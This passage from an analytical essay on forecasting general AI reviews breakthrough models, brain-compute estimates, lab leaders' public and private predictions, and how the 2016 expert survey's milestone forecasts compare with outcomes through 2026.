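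He thought the spread of deep learning to so many tasks had made the second view more plausible. He saw a real possibility that deep learning plus one to three more breakthroughs of similar importance would be enough for transformative AI.

A simple model shows why the number of breakthroughs matters so much. Suppose that researchers have to make k breakthroughs one after another, that each takes m years on average, and that the waits vary randomly. With x = 20/m, the chance of making all of them within 20 years is

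1 − e^(−x) · (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

| Breakthroughs needed | Chance if each takes 10 years on average | Chance if each takes 20 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 63% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% |
| 3 | 32% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.00001% |

General AI within 20 years is therefore a serious possibility for someone who expects to need two or three more breakthroughs, but not for someone who expects to need ten. The result is less extreme if different teams can work on the problems at the same time. If each problem takes an average of 20 years, the chance of solving three separate problems within 20 years is then 25 percent, compared with about 1 percent for ten. People disagreed about how many breakthroughs were still needed, and the model does not estimate that number.

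Deep learning had succeeded on many tasks, but mainly ones with plenty of examples, a simulator that was easy to run or a clear score, so its success did not show that it was general enough to work on tasks without them. Doubters could point to its poor results on common sense and on applying what it had learned from one task to another. Language models have since supported the view that a few methods can handle many tasks, because one kind of network, trained on the single task of predicting text, turned out to be useful for writing, programming, translation and much else.

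### What the laboratories set out to build

Several laboratories had bet on general methods. DeepMind's stated aim was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. One of its founders, Shane Legg, had earlier worked out a definition of intelligence with Marcus Hutter: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

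Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

where the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate and V(μ, π) is the reward the agent can expect to earn in one of them. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more. Nobody can calculate this sum, but it explains why DeepMind wanted one learning method for dozens of different games.

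Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, the investor Sam Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. In a post on its technical goals, OpenAI (2016) proposed to measure how well an agent could achieve "its user's intended goal in a wide range of environments". This is close to Legg and Hutter's wording, which doesn't mention a user. OpenAI planned to build one agent that could play a wide variety of games and another that could follow complex instructions in ordinary language and ask about anything ambiguous. VentureBeat's *OpenAI says it will build a household robot and intelligent agents* reported that the laboratory also wanted an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework, much like the milestone that some researchers had suggested to the White House.

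At Facebook, Tomas Mikolov, Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni published a roadmap towards machine intelligence in November 2015. They thought that a useful general machine needed above all to communicate in language and to learn new skills quickly. They proposed training it in a simulated world made entirely of text. A scripted teacher would first reward the machine for simple things, such as repeating a command, then for moving around and fetching objects, and later for tasks that combined earlier lessons. Since the teacher would give few rewards, the machine would have to reuse what it had learned. Once it understood enough language, people could replace the scripted teacher.

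These programmes are good evidence that capable researchers thought general AI was worth working on, but they set no dates. OpenAI wrote that promising methods existed for answering questions and for translation, but not for carrying on a conversation or fully understanding a document. The roadmap described what a machine should learn but did not specify which algorithm could learn it.

The laboratories were also poor judges of which route would work. In January 2018 Brockman still described self-play as OpenAI's credible path. By December Altman was reporting fast progress on language, and that work led to the GPT models. OpenAI closed its robotics group in 2021. Researchers can be right that a few methods may be enough and still be wrong about which ones, and such mistakes take time to correct.

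### Computing power and the brain

People have often tried to date general AI by estimating how much computation a brain does and when a computer will do as much at a reasonable price. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known estimate in the 1990s by starting from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He judged that it detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so

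1,000,000 × 10 × 100 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second

Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several methods of estimating how much computing power would match the brain's abilities, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough, given the right software, and unlikely that it would take more than 10^21. A 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom on copying a brain in software gave higher figures, because a copy has to reproduce the brain's cells as well as its abilities. It estimated that simulating when each cell fires would take about 10^18 operations per second, and simulating the electrical activity within cells about 10^22.

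Nvidia's Titan X, a graphics card from August 2016 that cost $1,200, could do about 10^13 operations per second. If a brain does C operations per second, it takes C/10^13 such cards to match it. If the speed available for $1,200 doubles every two years, a single card will be enough after

2 · log₂(C / 10^13) years

| Estimate | Operations per second | Cards in 2016 | Cost in 2016 | Years until one card is enough |
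|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 10 | $12,000 | 7 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | 100 | $120,000 | 13 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing of cells | 10^18 | 100,000 | $120 million | 33 |
| Carlsmith, unlikely to need more | 10^21 | 100 million | $120 billion | 53 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, activity within cells | 10^22 | 1 billion | $1.2 trillion | 60 |

These figures count only the cards and assume that they run at full speed. The date depends almost entirely on which estimate of the brain's computing power one uses, with each tenfold increase in the estimate adding about seven years.

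The estimated price of hardware as powerful as a brain also depends on what is measured. AI Impacts suggested comparing how fast brains and computers move information between their parts, because communication often limits large computers. A brain has roughly 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 connections, each of which carries a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second on average, for a total of 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 signals a second. In 2015 a computer that could match this rate cost about $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, at least a hundred times as much as a well-paid human worker. Moravec's method implied about $3 an hour, according to Muehlhauser, which was already cheaper than a human worker.

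Muehlhauser gave these extrapolations very little weight. Most of the AI scientists he had talked to thought that software would hold the field back. For example, computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, but nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own energy and worked with others to build a home in the wild. He also wasn't much impressed that hardware trends agreed with expert surveys, since many of the experts surveyed already knew about Moravec's extrapolations. The low estimates also create a problem for anyone who expects general AI to follow from more hardware, because if $3 an hour had already bought enough computation for a brain, something else was missing.

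Running a program also takes much less computation than training it. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that does 10^15 operations per second has done about 10^24 operations. A single Titan X would need more than 3,000 years to do that many.

Sutskever made a better version of the hardware argument in a July 2017 email to Musk and Brockman, which OpenAI (2024) published during a lawsuit. He argued that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments and use a bigger model if training takes less time. The speed of computers, he concluded, therefore limits what researchers can discover. He compared AI to physics, where cleverness can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small. He thought several key ideas were still missing, but expected researchers to find them once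 they could run the right experiments.

Sutskever also expected hardware for deep learning to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors. If they were as fast as a Titan X, 10^24 operations would have taken them about five years. After four years of the growth he expected, hardware would be 10,000 times faster and could do the same work in less than five hours. Sutskever did not give this calculation, but it shows why he could write that in four years an overnight experiment might have "an actual chance of waking up to AGI, given the right algorithm".

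That last condition is the weak point, because faster computers let researchers test more ideas without ensuring that the right one is among them. Neural networks are an old idea that only worked once computers were fast enough, but they are a single example, and Sutskever chose it after it had succeeded. He was also wrong to forecast that chips would become ten times faster every year, and developers got much of their extra computation by buying many more chips. Still, the next decade supported his main point better than the view that hardware was unimportant, because language models improved a great deal as developers trained larger ones on more data.

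### Rutherford and Szilard

Stuart Russell used a story from physics to answer people who thought AI could pose no risk for centuries. In a September 1933 speech, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read about the speech and thought of the neutron chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split others. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes Russell as saying that less than 24 hours separated the two events.

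Russell's story is a good reply to anyone who is sure that general AI is far away. Rutherford knew as much about nuclear physics as anyone, yet his failure to see a practical way to release energy from atoms was weak evidence that none existed. A researcher in 2016 who saw no path to general AI was in a similar position.

It does not follow that general AI was near. Suppose that a decisive idea is equally likely to turn up in any year. If the average wait is m years, the chance that it turns up within 20 is

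1 − e^(−20/m)

If the idea needed for general AI is equally likely to come at any time, the chance that it comes within 20 years is 33 percent for an average wait of 50 years and 4 percent for an average wait of 500. In both cases the idea could come tomorrow and would surprise everyone when it did, so the possibility of surprise does not help to decide which average is right.

The example is also unusual, and Russell presumably chose it for that reason. Physicists have worked on fusion power since the 1950s, and many expected it within a few decades, but there is still no commercial plant. And Szilard's idea was far from a working reactor. He did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann did not discover that uranium could be split until 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942. Nine years is much more warning than 24 hours, but it is still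 short compared with "centuries".

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used to answer questions about when human-level AI would arrive with "between five and five hundred years", according to his fellow researcher David McAllester. Russell's comparison supports roughly the same attitude. It is a reason to prepare for general AI early, but not to expect it by a particular date.

### What laboratory leaders said in public and in private

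If the people running the laboratories had expected general AI much sooner than they admitted, their public caution would be misleading evidence. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its non-profit mission, made it possible to check this for one laboratory. The evidence included hundreds of pages of private emails, messages and notes (Gold and Delouya, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, 2026). The judge dismissed Musk's claims after the jury decided in May 2026 that he had sued too late, so the verdict has no bearing on what the emails mean (Los Angeles Times, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, 2026).

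OpenAI was a party to the case, and it chose which emails to publish and blacked out parts of them. But it was trying to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company, so it had little reason to choose emails for what they predicted about AI.

| Date | Who | Audience | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-2015 | Legg, DeepMind | Public | Human-level AI in the mid-2020s |
| December 2015 | OpenAI | Public | "Hard to predict" when human-level AI might come within reach |
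| February 2016 | Musk | Private | DeepMind's chance of a "deep mind" likely to pass 10 percent within two to three years |
| February 2016 | Sutskever | Private | Key ideas missing, no date |
| July 2017 | Sutskever | Private | Enough computation in as little as four years, the algorithm two to four years later |
| January 2018 | Brockman | Private | Reputable people can be convinced that AGI could happen within ten years |
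| Undated | Brockman | Public | AGI possible "on a timescale relevant to my lifetime" |

In early 2016 OpenAI's leading scientist, Ilya Sutskever, was about as cautious in private as OpenAI was in public. OpenAI's launch statement described existing systems as impressive but narrow. Two months later Musk complained in an email that researchers were taking surprisingly long to work out how machines could form concepts. Sutskever replied that concepts were only one of several unsolved problems, along with unsupervised learning, transfer learning and lifelong learning, and that AI was doing "pretty badly with language right now". He added that big computers helped but ideas mattered more.

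Musk's own number is hard to take as a forecast, because he was urging OpenAI to hire faster and immediately added that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. A few days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", in an email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. These emails show what DeepMind's rivals feared, but not what its leaders privately believed. Legg had publicly given an earlier date than almost anyone at OpenAI gave in private.

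By July 2017 Sutskever had become much more optimistic in private. His estimate of "as little as four years" covers only the computation, and adding his two to four years for the algorithm gives a date between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI said nothing like this in public at the time. Its charter of April 2018 called the timeline to AGI uncertain, and Brockman's public phrase about his lifetime in *The OpenAI Mission* is consistent with a wait of ten years or fifty. In November 2018, however, Sutskever told a conference that people should take near-term AGI seriously as a possibility.

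The private dates were not necessarily more honest or better informed than the public ones. Founders have as much reason to sound optimistic to a wealthy backer as companies have to sound careful in public. In his email, Sutskever asked for money to expand from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors and promised that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. Brockman's sentence about ten years comes from a summary of fundraising conversations and describes what he and Sutskever could convince other people of, although they presumably believed it too.

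OpenAI's internal updates from the summer of 2017 also contain shorter-term forecasts, most of which were much too early. In June, Sutskever expected to solve the one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2 within a month. It took two, and OpenAI had the advantage of a simulator and a game with a clear winner. He also expected a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, or do something equally difficult, within six months, but OpenAI didn't announce the cube result until October 2019. The July email included a promise to "completely solve" adversarial images by the end of August, which nobody has done in the nine years since. It also included a forecast that by July 2020 AI would have solved robotics, proved a long-standing theorem and begun to win programming contests consistently. None of this had happened by then.

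In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to OpenAI's other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Two months later Brockman proposed telling *Wired* something similar, that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be in the long term, though he didn't mention recruitment. OpenAI's founders therefore expected a time when outsiders would know less than insiders about the best systems. Once that happened, a general survey of researchers would be a weaker guide to how close general AI was.

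## How the forecasts of 2016 compare with what happened

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2061, but the 2016 researcher survey also asked when 32 specific tasks, which it called milestones, would become feasible. As with HLMI, half of the respondents gave dates and half gave probabilities. By mid-2026, the median date for a 50% chance of feasibility had passed for 28 of the 32 tasks. The other four were proving publishable theorems, matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest, writing a bestseller, and translating a newly discovered language from a single parallel text.

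### Fifteen of the 32 tasks

The wording in quotation marks and the medians in this table come from AI Impacts. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't check that directly, so the last column records what people have done in public. "Not shown" means that no widely accepted result meets the wording.

| Task | Years to a 50% chance | Chance within 10 years | Outcome by late 2026 |
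|---|---|---|---|
| "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | 3 (2019) | 70% | Met in 2019 |
| "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players" | 4 (2020) | 90% | Not shown |
| "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time", from video of the screen | 5 (2021) | 70% | Not shown, though a program came close in 2019 |
| "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 5.5 (2021–22) | 55% | Not shown |
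| "Write an essay for a high-school history class" that earns high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 7 (2023) | 25% | Met in 2022 or 2023 |
| "Defeat the best Go players" after training on no more games than they have played | 8.5 (2024–25) | 10% | Not shown |
| "Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge" | 10 (2026) | 50% | Disputed (2020) |
| "Transcribe human speech with a variety of accents in a noisy environment" like a typical person | 10 (2026) | 65% | Met in 2022 |
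| "Write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort" | 10 (2026) | 50% | Met in 2021 |
| "Compose a song that is good enough to reach the US Top 40", as an audio file | 10 (2026) | 27.5% | Disputed (2025) |
| "Beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets" with a two-legged robot | 10 (2026) | 30% | Disputed (2026) |
| "Physically assemble any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions", without specialised hardware | 10 (2026) | 57.5% | Not shown |
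| "Write a novel or short story good enough" for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 30 (2046) | 1% | Not shown |
| "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition" | 35 (2051) | 5% | Met in 2025 |
| "Routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today", and choose the theorems | 50 (2066) | 5% | Disputed |

Most of the verdicts depend on how strictly one reads the wording. Pluribus, a poker program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm described in *Science* in 2019, beat groups of five professionals at six-player Texas hold 'em. Everyone started each hand with the same number of chips, whereas players in a World Series tournament have to manage a stack that grows or shrinks. The three judges who did the scoring in Asterisk accepted Pluribus anyway.

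DeepMind's AlphaStar, described in *Nature* in 2019, ranked above 99.8 percent of active StarCraft 2 players. The survey's task requires beating the best players using video of the screen, whereas AlphaStar received a list of visible units from the game's software. AlphaGo Zero also fell short of the survey's Go task, which allows only as many training games as the best human players have played. It played millions of games against itself, compared with about 50,000 in Lee Sedol's lifetime, by the survey's estimate.

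Scorers disagree about whether AI has completed the Atari task. The survey's organisers counted it as done ahead of schedule in a post called *Atari early*, after Agent57 succeeded on the standard set of 57 games in 2020. Levermore (2023), a researcher who scored all 32 milestones, and Asterisk both marked it as not done. The survey's wording was "all Atari games", of which there are hundreds. But researchers in 2016 normally meant the standard set when they talked about Atari, so the organisers' reading seems closer to what respondents had in mind.

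The full wording of the Python task allows the program only a specification of a sorted list and some examples of lists partway through a quicksort. OpenAI's Codex, which Mark Chen and colleagues described in 2021, worked from English instructions, and its training data almost certainly contained many versions of quicksort. Both scorings count the task as done, though a strict judge would want a test with an algorithm the model had never seen.

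Levermore marked the school essay as not done by his cut-off of February 2023. A month later OpenAI released GPT-4, which got the top mark in Advanced Placement US history, an exam that includes essays. According to a comment under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, another copy of Levermore's article, GPT-4 was left out because it was not yet public at the cut-off, though it seemed to have been fully capable by then. The term "plagiarism detectors" has also become ambiguous. In 2016 it meant software that looks for copied passages, and a language model's essay easily passes that check. Schools now also use software that tries to recognise machine writing.

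OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, transcribed recordings of varied quality almost as well as professionals, and the survey had only asked about a typical person's level. The forecast for songs is harder to judge. In November 2025 a song credited to Breaking Rust, an AI-generated act, topped a *Billboard* chart of country downloads. That chart counts only purchases, so a song can lead it with far fewer listeners than it would need to reach the Top 40. It is also unclear how much of the song a person wrote.

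The Putnam contest was the clearest surprise. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best human score was 90. Those problems were already public, so they might have been in the model's training data. A few weeks later, a program from the company Axiom removed most of that doubt by solving the new 2025 exam, though it needed more than the allotted time for some problems.

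Language models also began to solve open research problems in 2025 and 2026, including several posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The milestone requires a system to produce new proofs routinely, at the level of top journals, and to choose for itself what is worth proving. Mathematicians disagree about how much of this the models do.

Among the physical tasks, robots can now fold clothes, as the company Physical Intelligence showed in 2024, but they have been slower than shop staff. In April 2026 news agencies reported that a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Honor had finished a half marathon in Beijing in about 50 minutes, faster than any person has run the distance. The race in the survey was 5 kilometres against human runners, whereas the robot ran 21 kilometres on a separate track, but its pace would have been fast enough to win the shorter race.

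### How accurate the forecasts were

Levermore gave the survey's median forecasts a Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²

over all tasks. Here p is the probability that respondents gave for a task, and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The forecasts scored 0.21. He judged that 10 tasks had become feasible by February 2023 and that respondents had expected about nine.

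He then tested whether a simple correction would have helped. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29, so the respondents as a group had been neither too hopeful nor too cautious. When he shuffled the dates among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31, so the respondents had known something about which tasks would come first.

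These results are less reliable than they look. Levermore rounded most probabilities down. The forecast for writing Python code, for instance, was 10 percent within three years and 50 percent within ten, and he counted it as 10 percent at five and a half years. He also calls his verdicts somewhat subjective, such as the one on explaining a machine's moves in a game "in a way that feels concise and complete to a layman". A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* wanted to count that task as done, partly because ChatGPT had explained its chess moves well until it began making impossible moves. The survey's wording requires only that the explanation satisfy a layman, not that it give the real reason for the move.

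The answers about the chance within ten years can now be scored, which was not yet possible in 2023. For the eleven tasks in the table without a disputed outcome, those answers have a Brier score of 0.35, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time. The eleven are not a random sample, since they include the most surprising cases. The score also depends heavily on which tasks are judged feasible. It improves to 0.24 if Angry Birds and StarCraft are both counted as feasible, on the assumption that a rich laboratory could have won at them if it had wanted to.

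Respondents seem to have been too sure of the tasks they considered easy. For nine of the 32 tasks, the half who gave dates put the chance of success by 2026 at 90 percent or more. If those forecasts were good, about one of the nine would have failed, but at least three (Angry Birds, StarCraft and laundry) remain undemonstrated. With good forecasts and independent outcomes, three or more failures would happen only about 5 percent of the time. Among the tasks respondents considered hard, the Putnam result came six years before the date by which they had given it a 10 percent chance.

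The forecast dates look rough. The median answer was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks, including tasks as different as assembling LEGO and discovering the laws of a simulated world.

Asterisk found a stronger reason for doubt in the 2022 survey, in which a mostly new group of researchers answered the same questions. The 2016 respondents had predicted that AI would manage the school essay by 2023, but the 2022 respondents, surveyed a few months before ChatGPT's release, predicted 2025. For five tasks that the magazine's judges thought ChatGPT could do when it was released, the 2022 median forecasts were four to ten years away. Respondents also gave future dates for tasks the judges considered already achieved, such as 2027 for poker. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved later by three years.

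Muehlhauser's doubts about dates for general AI may apply here too. If people choose a number of years to express how hard a task sounds, the 2016 group was partly lucky that the medium-hard tasks were achieved when predicted. But respondents may also have read the tasks more strictly than the judges did. One task in the survey was to answer factual questions better than an expert with internet access, and early ChatGPT often made up its answers. A researcher who said "five years" in 2022 may have known what language models could do but set a higher standard than the judges for "better than an expert".

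### Mathematics, writing, games and physical tasks

By 2023, Levermore thought AI had progressed faster than expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. The later results support only part of this view.

Mathematics fits best, because the Putnam result came about 26 years earlier than forecast. Code came five years early. Writing is less clear, since the school essay came almost exactly on time and the forecast date for a bestseller is still 20 years away. A place on the bestseller list also depends on marketing and a well-known name, so it would be weak evidence about quality either way.

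The forecasts for games show no common pattern. Poker was on time, Atari was six years early if Agent57 counts, and Angry Birds and StarCraft are years overdue. A lack of interest may explain the delay with Angry Birds. *Atari early* reports that the contest's website cited the survey's forecast as pressure to do better, but no leading laboratory has had much reason to spend a year on the game. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what was feasible, which is what the survey asked about.

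Handling objects was clearly harder for robots than respondents thought. Companies have spent heavily on robots, so lack of interest cannot explain the delay in folding laundry. Robots could run at about the time respondents expected, but running does not require handling objects.

The errors track how hard a task is for people more closely than they track its subject. Respondents expected machines to soon fold a shirt or play Angry Birds, which almost anyone can learn to do. They thought machines were decades from doing well on the Putnam or proving a publishable theorem, which very few people can do. Hans Moravec had warned in the 1980s that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, and that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines. A likely reason for the Putnam result is that mathematics, unlike laundry, has a large written record and many answers that a program can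 check automatically, so a model can practise without a person marking its work.

Researchers had partly corrected these forecasts by 2022. According to Asterisk, they then expected AI to match humans on the Putnam by 2027 and to prove publishable theorems by 2037, which was 24 and 29 years earlier than they had forecast in 2016.

### The dated claims of the polls and panels

Several forecasts of general AI itself have now come due.

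| Claim | Due | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents: 10% chance of HLMI | 2022 | Passed without HLMI |
| Muehlhauser: no HLMI within ten years | 2025 | Correct |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents: 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | Passed without HLMI |
| Etzioni's fellows: none chose superintelligence within ten years | March 2026 | Correct |
| Legg: human-level AI | Mid-2020s | Depends on the definition |
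| One Hundred Year Study: changes in city transport | 2030 | Open |
| National Science and Technology Council: general AI very unlikely | 2036 | Open |
| Karnofsky: at least a 10% chance of transformative AI | 2036 | Open |
| Etzioni's fellows: 92.5% chose more than 25 years or never | 2041 | Open |

A 10 percent forecast is not wrong because the event failed to happen. Compare someone who gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2022 with a sceptic who gave it 1 percent. The first had put 90 percent on the actual outcome and the second 99 percent, so the outcome favours the sceptic by a factor of

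0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

It would take about 24 independent failures of this kind to favour the sceptic ten to one. The years since 2016 therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the early minority in the surveys was foolish. The same will be true of Karnofsky's estimate if transformative AI has not arrived by 2036. If it has, the evidence will favour him over someone who said 1 percent by ten to one or more.

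The National Science and Technology Council's claim is more at risk of being proved wrong, because "very unlikely" within 20 years assigns a low probability. Ten of those years remain. The forecast by the fellows Etzioni surveyed carries a similar risk but runs until 2041.

The Stanford panel made more concrete predictions about transport in a typical North American city by 2030. It wrote that self-driving vehicles would soon be commonplace. It expected city-dwellers to own fewer cars and live further from work once cars drove better than people. It also thought flying vehicles and personal robots would probably be part of the change.

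Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several large American cities, and Waymo alone gives hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week. Most cities still have none. Americans have not given up owning cars, and passengers cannot yet routinely take a flying taxi to work. The panel was right about the technology but probably expected cities to adapt to it sooner than they will, because people replace cars slowly and move house even more slowly.

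The surveyed researchers gave truck driving an even chance of being automated by 2026 in both versions of the question. Driverless trucks have begun to carry freight on a few highway routes in Texas. To do the whole job "better and more cheaply", machines would also have to handle roads, weather and loading bays that these routes mostly avoid. The forecast is therefore roughly right for highway driving but somewhat too early for the whole job.

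### How researchers changed their dates

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 that again questioned people who had answered in 2016, 49 of whom replied. Their combined date for an even chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people, a change of this size could easily be due to chance. The new respondents gave 2060, for a slightly easier definition that covered almost all economically relevant tasks. Three years of progress, including AlphaStar, Pluribus and GPT-2, had not brought general AI any closer in researchers' estimates.

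Katja Grace led the original survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The combined forecasts for an even chance were as follows.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Years away | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* gives the 2022 date for HLMI. The 2023 results come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The figures for the 2024 round, which appeared only in September 2026, come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

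The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved in the six years to 2022, then came forward by 17 years over the next two. ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. GPT-3 had been public for two years before the 2022 survey and had changed the forecasts little, so the researchers seem to have reacted more to a widely used product than to the first published evidence of what language models could do. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reports that the forecast for a narrower achievement, an AI-written bestseller, also shortened, from 30 years away in 2016 to ten in 2022 and about seven in 2023.

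The samples also changed. The first two rounds invited authors from two machine learning conferences, and later rounds invited authors from six conferences and journals. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. But staff at the leading AI companies, who tend to expect general AI sooner, are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at these venues, according to Portfolio's report on the survey. Only about 10 percent of the people invited in 2024 replied.

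The wording of the question has affected the forecasts in every round of the survey. In 2024 respondents put full automation 56 years after HLMI, compared with 77 years in 2016. The organisers do not know why the gap is so large. Researchers have thought much more about AI since 2016, but their answers are still inconsistent.

Good forecasts should be about as likely to move later as earlier, because a forecaster who expects to name an earlier date next year already has a reason to name it today. Three revisions in the same direction are too few to show that researchers are systematically slow to update, and a real surprise such as ChatGPT would justify a large revision. But the 2042 date comes from answers given in December 2024, and it would be odd to assume that the same people would still give that date in late 2026.

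In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", who have good forecasting records on other subjects. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert put an 80 percent chance on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute's definition requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Although this leaves out physical work such as laundry, the dates are later than the 2042 of the 2024 survey, which required every task.

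The panel also predicted how long a software task AI models would be able to complete by the end of 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it, and reports the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. In May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, already within the range of the panel's median predictions for the end of the year. Panellists who underestimate progress over a few months may be underestimating it over decades too. But outperforming nearly every professional takes more than completing longer software tasks, and the long-range forecasts depend mostly on the other abilities required.

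### Whether present systems are general

In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, hinted that the release of GPT-6 Astra might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a *Bloomberg* article. Nobody could seriously have said this of AlphaGo in 2016. A single model now writes programs, essays and proofs, so the leading systems are no longer narrow as the term was used in 2016.

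That does not make them general. They meet neither definition of HLMI, because both include a great deal of physical work, and robots are still far behind on household tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

The harder case is the National Science and Technology Council's definition, which requires human-level performance "across the full range of cognitive tasks". Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) says that Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model tested on analog clocks read the time correctly only 50.1 percent of the time. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work, the success rate had risen from 12 to about 66 percent.

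Newer models have come out since those tests, and the clock problem may well be solved soon, but the argument doesn't depend on it. People who take "full range" literally will keep finding simple things that a model gets wrong, and won't call it general until there are none. Others think of general ability as an average, and will point out that people have gaps too and that few could win an olympiad medal. The Council never had to choose between these readings, because in 2016 no system came close to meeting either.

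A poll by the publication Cybernews in early October 2026 shows how far researchers are from agreeing. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the answers of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers:

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| When will AGI exist? | It already does | 22.3% |
| | Within two years | 24.3% |
| | In three to five years | 19.4% |
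| | Never | 3.9% |
| Are current methods enough? | Yes | 19.4% |
| | Possibly | 26.2% |
| | No, AGI needs a fundamental discovery | 52.4% |

The poll is small, with a sampling error of about plus or minus eight percentage points on the first figure, and people who answer an online poll about AGI may be unusually interested in it. Its definition of AGI was also fairly easy to meet: a system had to perform a *wide* range of intellectual tasks, including tasks it was not trained for, at the level of a well-trained person. Even so, only 23 of the 103 thought present systems met it. More than half believed AGI needed a fundamental discovery, as Marcus and LeCun had argued before language models took their present form.
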